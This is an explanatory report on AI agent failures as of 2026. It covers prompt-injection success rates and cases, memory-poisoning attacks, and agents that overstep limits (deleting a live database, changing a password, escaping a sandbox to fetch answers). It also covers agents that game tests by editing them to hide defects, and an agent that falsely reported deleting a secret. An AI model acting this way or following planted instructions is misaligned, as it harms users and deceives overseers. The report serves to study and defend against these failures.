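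Participants in the contest could also play the user, so its results cover more than indirect injection. In one example from Zou and colleagues, a user persuades a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Even so, the difference between one failure in thirty attempts and near-certain failure within a hundred matters when interpreting any such figure.

### The arithmetic of repetition

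If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against an agent that resists 99% of attacks. Even resending the same text can help the attacker, because the model's output is partly random.

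Real attempts are seldom independent. The table shows how much this matters by comparing published results with what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt. The results for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen come from VentureBeat, and two more figures come from the Fable 5.1 card.

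| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula is close for small numbers of attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chances for large ones, probably because attacks work better in some scenarios than in others. If an attack always works in one of ten scenarios and never works in the other nine, the average success rate is 10% on the first attempt and still 10% after a thousand, whereas the formula gives near-certain success after a thousand. More generally, when *p* varies between scenarios, the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is at least as large as its value at the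 average *p*, so the formula overestimates the attacker's chances.

An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can raise *p* from one attempt to the next, so the chance of success on the first attempt is a poor guide to the chance on the hundredth. When an attack targets many people at once, the expected number of victims depends only on the average chance of success. If an email has a 1% chance of working on each of a thousand assistants, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the assistants run the same model in the same scaffold, the outcomes may be closely linked, with no victims from most emails and hundreds from one.

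### Success rates in late 2026

The Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026, contains unusually detailed results. One set is from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It uses 1,804 attacks from public contests, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios involving coding, other tools and screen control. The separate coding and screen-control tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks through repeated attempts on the test scenarios. For the browser test, attackers developed their texts against the older Opus 4.7. The safeguards in the last column are mainly probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions; in the browser test, a classifier also checks the agent's actions.

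| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | At least one success | Successful attempts with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest attacks | up to 15 | 0.1% (first attempt) | 1.0% | not reported |
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% |
| Screen control, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% |
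| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% |

One model thus has an attack success rate of 0.1% or 57%, depending on the test. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create false confidence. The two coding rows support this warning because they differ only in the attacker's training. The change for Opus 5 is even larger, from 2.68% to 90.93%.

Much of the coding result comes from a guardrail against hacking that made these attacks more likely to succeed. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving dangerous hacking, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through the older model. Across both coding tests, Fable 5.1 answered about 3,200 requests itself, and no attack on those requests succeeded.

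Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable in coding. Gray Swan trained the original Shade attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the newer ones, so the attacker could not learn Fable 5.1's own weaknesses. On the contest attacks, which nobody had optimized in this way, passing requests to the older model made no measurable difference.

Anthropic argues that the Shade tests are harsher than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. The point about detection is reasonable, but the one about setup is weaker for a widely sold product, since an attacker can install a copy, practice on it in private, and then send only an attack that works.

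Comparisons between companies are less certain. Gray Swan tested the models with attacks from the contests, but Anthropic published the comparison and left out models that the contests had targeted, because attackers had tailored their texts to those models. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

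OpenAI has tended to test more narrowly. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. This pattern would be expected if a scaffold gives attackers more ways to reach the model.

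Progress has continued unevenly since Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also finds the new model more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, writes that the cheaper Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and screen control. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly in tasks where it controlled a screen. Companies that use cheap models as sub-agents to read long documents may therefore be using their least resistant models for the work most exposed to injection.

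### Attacks on products in use

In August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an agent can pass every scenario in a safety test and still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's automatic mode, which checks actions without asking the user. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that Rehberger's attack then worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials.

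The user asked the agent to summarize Rehberger's web page. The site was arranged so that the agent's sensible-looking attempts to read the page led it to run the attacker's code, though it refused to run a suspicious program it found on the way. The page never asked the agent to do anything harmful, so a filter that searches for planted commands would have had little to find.

The two results are compatible. Zero successes in 720 independent runs would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, because 0.996<sup>720</sup> is just over 0.05. Ten runs of one scenario aren't really independent, so the proper limit is higher. More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and Rehberger's was a different kind.

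Rehberger, PromptArmor and Aim Labs were demonstrating weaknesses, but criminals have used injection too. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that Cline, a popular coding agent, was using a Claude-based bot to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its public project page. Instructions in a report's title could take over the bot and, after several more steps, give an attacker the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline shut the bot down but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. Eight days after the disclosure, someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' machines. That version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small compared with what the same access would have allowed.

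Cases like this prove that the danger is real but don't show how common it is. The percentages in system cards describe the outcomes of attacks, not how many people attempt them. Counting victims is also difficult, because a hijacked agent uses valid tools under the user's own account, so its logs can look like ordinary work. For now, most of the evidence on frequency comes from individual disclosures, which overrepresent attacks that researchers look for or companies notice.

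## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can also do damage when its user is honest and nobody has planted instructions in what it reads. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from its user's inbox even though she had told it to ask first. Such failures fall into four rough kinds, which can be illustrated with the email assistant.

- The assistant misreads a vague request. The user writes "clean up my inbox", meaning that old mail should go to the archive, and the assistant deletes it.
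- It acts beyond what the user asked. The user wants only suggestions, but the assistant also cancels several subscriptions.
- It takes an irreversible step on a false belief. It finds a file called "invoice", concludes that the user has saved the attachment, and permanently deletes the email. The file is actually another supplier's invoice.
- It cheats to make the task look finished. The user asks it to deal with all the unread mail, and it marks everything as read.

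Real incidents often combine several of these failures, but the distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. For instance, a clearer request helps prevent misreadings, but it doesn't help when an assistant mistakes the wrong invoice for the right one.

### What the scaffold contributes

A chatbot can make the same mistakes in text, but the user can usually notice them before anything happens. In the basic agent loop, the scaffold runs a tool request as soon as the model writes it, so the user may learn how the model interpreted "clean up" only after the mail is gone.

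How far an agent can overreach depends on its permissions, and people usually grant access to a whole account rather than to one task. An assistant that needs mailbox access only to suggest deletions can often send mail too, and can use the mailbox to reset passwords on other sites.

Mistakes last longer in an agent because the scaffold keeps the history. If the model wrongly notes that the user has saved an invoice, that note stays in the prompt for every later call, alongside genuine tool results. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it. If the agent also saves the mistake in its long-term memory, it can carry over into later sessions.

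An agent is also more likely to make a rare error during a long task, just as an attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one over 200 steps is about 18%.

How sure an agent should be before acting depends on whether someone can undo the action. Suppose deleting an unneeded email is worth *b* to the user, deleting a needed one costs *L*, and *q* is the probability that the email is unneeded. On average, deletion is worthwhile only if *qb* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which means

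*q* > *L* / (*L* + *b*).

If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, the assistant needs to be 99.9% sure. A trash folder might reduce the loss to five times the benefit, and then 83% would be enough. Developers can reduce *L* with trash folders and backups, but the model has to judge *q* from text that may be wrong.

The scaffold often makes cheating possible by giving the model access to whatever measures its work. For example, a coding agent can usually edit the tests as well as the program. The model also normally decides when to stop, and many users read only its final message.

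### Two weeks with OpenClaw agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week exercise in February 2026 in which the organizers invited twenty AI researchers to try to break a small group of OpenClaw agents. Four agents used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to the chat service Discord, stored files and a shell for running commands.

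Several of the worst failures required an attacker. One researcher adopted the display name of the owner of an agent called Ash and opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier requests it had found suspicious. Ash followed the impostor's orders and deleted its memory and configuration files. Another researcher falsely claimed that a request was urgent and got a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. A third planted instructions in a document linked from Ash's memory, and Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down.

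Other failures needed only an ordinary request. When the owners told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The agent Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch for changes, it started two background scripts that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. The researcher had designed this request to cause a loop, but an honest user could easily have written it. When asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly described the waste, but it left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

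One case is harder to classify because the person making the request was testing the agent, though a worried colleague might have asked for the same thing. Natalie Shapira, who did not own Ash, gave it a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the related email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution, and she approved this twice. The reset wiped Ash's local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand, but the message remained in the mailbox on the provider's server. Ash still reported that it had deleted the secret. Asking for confirmation gave no protection because Ash asked someone who did not own the mailbox.

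These cases show that such failures can happen and how they develop, sometimes in enough detail to fix them. For example, the repeated replies stopped once the owners limited the agent to unread messages. However, the cases do not show how common the failures are, because Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate rates and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Their agents also had unrestricted shell access and talked to strangers, against OpenClaw's security advice, which probably produced more failures than a careful owner would see. On the other hand, the agents seldom used their ability to act on a schedule and kept asking people for instructions. More independent agents might have caused more trouble.

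Larger collections of incidents have a similar limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports that users posted on GitHub and discussion sites. A language model labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking (cheating), and a report could have several labels. The model rated 79% of the reports as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the number of uneventful sessions is unknown. Users may also overlook cheating more often than missing files, which could explain its small share.

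### A deleted database and a changed password

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from the company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. In screenshots that Lemkin posted on X, the agent wrote that it had acted after seeing empty query results. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

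The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and news stories repeated the word. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated it afterward from the text in its context window. Two weaknesses in the setup are easier to establish. The agent had permission to change the live database, and Lemkin's ban on changes existed only as text in the model's input. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate live databases from development databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

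Less is known about Hatch, an unreleased agent that Meta employees have been testing. *The agent was told to take the keys* (Churchill, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information. One employee connected a Gmail account to Hatch and later found that the agent had changed the password on one of the employee's accounts. In other tests, Hatch sent an email nobody had requested and moved travel reward points to a hospitality account instead of completing a booking.

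The password change and the email look like overreach. The transfer of points could also have been a misreading of the request, but it is impossible to tell without the request's wording. Churchill does not mention whether anyone recovered the points. Resetting a password is usually easy, but loyalty programs often treat transfers as final, so the transfer may have been the hardest action to undo, even though it seems the least alarming.

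### Cheating to look finished

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. OpenAI disclosed an extreme case in July 2026. According to TechTarget, two OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity challenge used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to retrieve answers to the challenge. Weeks later, researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had used an unintended internet connection to look up answers on GitHub.

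Tests on everyday tasks give a better comparison of models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, reports how often agents from 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected, so the term covers some overreach as well as faked success. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

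The table shows eight of the results. The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
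| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer does not always help predict how often a model cheats. Small differences between models are weak evidence because each scenario was run only a few times. As with attack success rates, an average can also hide large differences between scenarios. These differences matter because a user could avoid giving a model the one type of task in which it always cheats, but would have to monitor a model that cheats occasionally in every type.

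If these rates held for a company's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about eight of every thousand tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 628. Both numbers could be too high, because real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios written to measure cheating.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about more serious settings. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, summarized by InternetUA, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, which gives the argument some support.

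However, a high score on ordinary tasks is stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examined an earlier model in the same line as GPT-6.2 Astra. When testers asked it only to complete a simulated hacking evaluation, it attacked targets outside the permitted set more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what the finished product would allow.

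### Why measured rates differ so much

Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on the opportunities a test provides and on how testers look for cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked every run individually. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 37% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files.

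Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The gap is partly because Kouremetis's figure is a share of successful runs, while NIST's is a share of all records. NIST also cautions that its detection tool may have missed cases.

When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under such instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

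Agents sometimes cheat even when they understand the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions, then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. It used a language model to review the agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its rates as lower bounds because that model can miss cases. Efroni avoids the need for a reviewing model by building shortcuts into the tasks that a program can detect when an agent takes them.

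Agents that share their work can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

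The effect continued on new problems with an empty shared record. On these, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A scaffold that shows agents their teammates' past work can therefore spread a bad method along with the good ones, even after a reviewer has caught it.

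## What risks does long-term memory add?

Long-term memory carries text from one session into later ones, so an error or a planted instruction can affect an agent long after the session that produced it. Suppose the user tells the email assistant that it needn't ask before deleting old newsletters. The assistant saves a note that the user doesn't want to be asked before deletions, and loads it every day from then on. Nobody attacked the assistant, but the note is broader than the permission the user gave, so the assistant could now delete invoices without asking.

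### How a note outlives its session

In some systems the model writes notes itself, using a memory tool. In others a separate program reads the conversation afterward and extracts what seems worth keeping. When a new session begins, the scaffold either loads all the notes or searches for those that resemble the new request. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle as

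*M*<sub>t</sub> = *U*(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>) and *c*<sub>t</sub> = ρ(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *M*<sub>t</sub> is the memory after session *t*, τ<sub>t</sub> is everything that happened in that session, and *U* is the writing step. The retrieval step ρ takes the user's new request *x*<sub>t</sub> and returns *c*<sub>t</sub>, the notes that go into the prompt. Even if an attacker's email appears in only one session, ρ can return part of it in any later session once *U* has copied that part into memory.

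Text saved to memory often loses its context. An instruction from a stranger's email may end up in the agent's notes beside the user's real preferences. Yang and colleagues describe an email claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

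A bad entry can also lead to more bad entries. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where retrieval keeps returning the original entry, from propagation, where the agent acts on the entry and then writes new notes about what it did. After propagation, deleting the original entry is not enough, because the new notes remain.

Even correct notes can go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of memory stores that only ever added entries. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents with these stores did worse than agents with no memory. Removing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

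### Planting false memories

Attacks on an agent's memory have come to require less access. In AgentPoison, from 2024, the attacker needs a way to write to the memory store, and adds entries that the agent retrieves when a request contains a particular trigger phrase. The agent works normally on other requests, which makes the tampering hard to notice. In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker only talks to the agent like any other user, wording the queries so that the agent itself records harmful entries.

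MINJA threatens other people mainly when an agent keeps one memory for all its users. An attacker would have to log in as the victim to reach a private memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes earlier attacks as impractical for reasons like this.

The strongest attack of 2026 avoids both requirements. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) assumes that the attacker controls only something the assistant reads, such as a web page or shared document. The attacker cannot see the memory and takes no part in later conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues used language models to propose and criticize wordings, and developed templates that work with many documents and false memories.

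The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The table shows the rate at each stage for memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as a made-up preference for uploading exported files to an outside site. In these tests the model wrote its own memories, and the later task was on a related subject.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, once stored | Acted on, once retrieved |
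|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Over all three stages, between 3% and 66% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. When the later task was unrelated, at most 5% succeeded. False memories about a user's tastes or beliefs were easier to plant. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of them and Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%.

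Sonnet 4.6 had a low overall rate because it often refused to save the false memory in the first stage. It offered much less protection once a false memory was saved. The scaffold also mattered, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini.

They also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, where 24 of 25 worked on each. This shows that the method carries over to real products, but it does not give a typical success rate because they had selected attacks that already worked.

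Other memory designs are also vulnerable. Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks, each containing one poisoned tool result, and found that all five were susceptible. Tailoring the planted text to the system increased the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, so developers may have to give up some of memory's usefulness to make it safer. It is unknown how often criminals use such attacks. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that stored text can become "silently authoritative", but note that the research does not establish how common the problem is in deployed systems.

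### Harmless chores, harmful notes

Memory can cause harm even when there is no attacker and nothing stored is false. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small, legitimate jobs, let them write notes, and tested how those notes affected the same models in new sessions.

In the first experiment, the agents did 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the job and saved a note. The scaffold then loaded the note at the start of one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In 200 of these, the details contained a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, an optional check would have revealed a problem.

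Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary question or check in fewer than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

In one case, the user had told Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results without checking. Its later task was to apply payment settings that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The model applied them in all ten runs when its memory included a note from the earlier exchange, and in none of the ten runs without the note.

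The notes came only from coding chores but had about the same effect on everyday tasks. For example, Sonnet 4.6 canceled a care visit without mentioning that the patient's son had no training in giving her eye drops. A request to "prioritize speed here" also became a lasting rule. Notes from such requests led Sonnet 4.6 to act unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs.

By the earlier calculation for the email assistant, skipping confirmation is sensible for a to-do file because the possible loss, *L*, is small. The note records the permission to skip confirmation but not that a small *L* justified it.

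Notes also affected how the agents judged other people's work. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 21% of the time when the user had supposedly written it. This rose to 55% with notes from conversations in which users had asked for kindness after a painful event. Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 1% of sound arguments without notes, but in about 60% with notes from conversations in which users had complained that soft feedback let their mistakes through.

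The last experiment tested whether agents would cheat. The agents first repaired ten tests that were out of date, and often noted that the right response to a failing test was to update it. They then met 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. The agents could not edit the program, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem. The table shows how often they changed the test to hide the defect. It also shows their unsafe actions in everyday tasks where they should have asked the user.

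| Claude model | Unsafe actions, no memory | With transcript | With own note | Defects hidden, no memory | With transcript | With own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
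| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |

Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the legitimate repairs raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6.

The cheating rate of Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed, rising from 18% to 19%. However, these figures count runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among the runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%, so it may be less resistant than it appears from the overall rate.

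### Overgeneralizing when writing and when reading

A note can be too broad from the start. Liang and colleagues write sc(*H*) for the situations in which the lesson of the original conversation *H* applies, and sc(*m*) for the situations that the memory *m* covers. The agent has overgeneralized in writing if

sc(*m*) \ sc(*H*) ≠ ∅,

meaning that the memory covers at least one situation where the lesson does not apply. This was the usual outcome. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction.

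An agent can also overgeneralize when it reads a memory, by applying it to situations the memory doesn't cover. For example, it may read an accurate record that a user waived confirmation for one file and infer that the user never wants to be asked.

Raw transcripts prevent the writing error because they preserve the original conversation, including the fact that it was about a to-do file. This is probably why they usually caused less harm. On tasks involving a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts.

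The advantage of transcripts disappeared for some models when the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions that included a harmful one. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory, and both Opus models did slightly worse with transcripts. Liang and colleagues do not yet know why.

Wording notes more narrowly does not reliably prevent unsafe actions either. Notes that the judge rated as relatively narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely wrote its notes as standing rules, but the notes still raised its rate of hiding defects from 36% to 96%.

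These experiments do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes tasks to expose the problem and loaded the relevant note every time, whereas a real agent may have hundreds of notes and retrieve only a few. In addition, five of the six models came from Anthropic. Still, the increases are so large that even a much weaker effect would matter for an agent that handles payments.

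### When merging memories removes their limits

Many memory systems regularly condense conversations into short facts and merge them with older entries. This can preserve a claim but lose the limits on its use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authority collapse". If the user says "I live in Seattle", an agent may reasonably update the user's profile. If the same claim comes from someone else's report, the agent should ask first. Once the system has condensed both to "The user lives in Seattle", the agent cannot tell them apart.

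Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user had stated or approved a claim. They ran these through seven methods of writing memories, each with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority it should not have had. The other combination avoided this only because it saved none of the 350 claims that lacked the user's approval.

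On average, about 17.8% of the unapproved claims gained authority, a much lower rate than "48 of 49" might suggest. Another 8.2% kept their limits, and the systems did not save the remaining 74.0%. Of the claims they did save, roughly two in three lost their limits.

Losing the source of a memory affects what agents do. When Zhan and colleagues gave models a memory with no indication of its source, the models took the forbidden action about as often as the equivalent permitted one (50.3% and 49.4% of cases). Stating the source in the text of the memory lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Summaries within a single session can similarly drop a user's rules, as a later section explains.

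### Can memory change an agent's values?

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that memory can change an agent's alignment even while the language model's weights stay fixed. Developers have a strong incentive to add memory because an agent that remembers solutions is more useful than one that starts afresh each time. New beliefs change how the agent applies its values, even if the values themselves stay the same. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and honest toward people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion. It would then apply the same principles very differently.

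Herd sees no easy way to block such beliefs while allowing useful ones, because the agent learns both from its work. An agent that reflects on its own values might make them more consistent, but Herd thinks it is hard to predict whether the result would be better or worse. The essay's evidence is thin. It cites reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware, and Herd had not checked them.

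*The Memory Trap* provides better evidence for part of the argument, because notes changed the agents' behavior while their weights stayed the same. But those notes were about a user's preferences and a way of repairing tests. They did not come from an agent rethinking its values, so Herd's more ambitious prediction has still not been tested directly.

### How memory can help oversight

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) argues that an agent's memory of events it took part in could help it deceive people, because a long deception requires keeping track of what it has done and told others. Such memory could also help the agent learn when safety audits usually happen. But people cannot watch everything an agent does, and an accurate record would let them find out what it did and why. DeChant adds that an agent's own history is easier to withhold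 from it than general knowledge, which it could look up online.

DeChant proposes four principles:

- People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories, for privacy and to influence what the agent does later.
- Memories should be separate from the rest of the system, because it is hard to remove information reliably once it is spread through a model's weights.
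- Agents should not be able to edit their memories after creating them, since an agent could otherwise improve its apparent performance by altering the record.

Notes in text files satisfy the third principle and appear to satisfy the first. Many current agents violate the fourth because they rewrite their own notes. This can be dangerous even when the agent has no bad motives. The OpenClaw agent Ash, for example, deleted its memory files because an impostor ordered it to. One solution would be to keep both a permanent log for people to inspect and working notes that the agent can revise.

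### How well the defenses work

The simplest defense is to tell the model not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that, with carefully optimized instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of false memories about tastes and beliefs, down from 95.0%. When they adapted the attack to these instructions, the share rose to 64.6%.

Provenance labels, which record where a memory came from and what it may authorize, have produced the best results so far. In a complete test by Zhan and colleagues, one model wrote the memories and another identified each memory's source. The labels reduced forbidden actions from 59 of 350 cases to none and barely changed the number of permitted actions (139 without labels, 140 with them).

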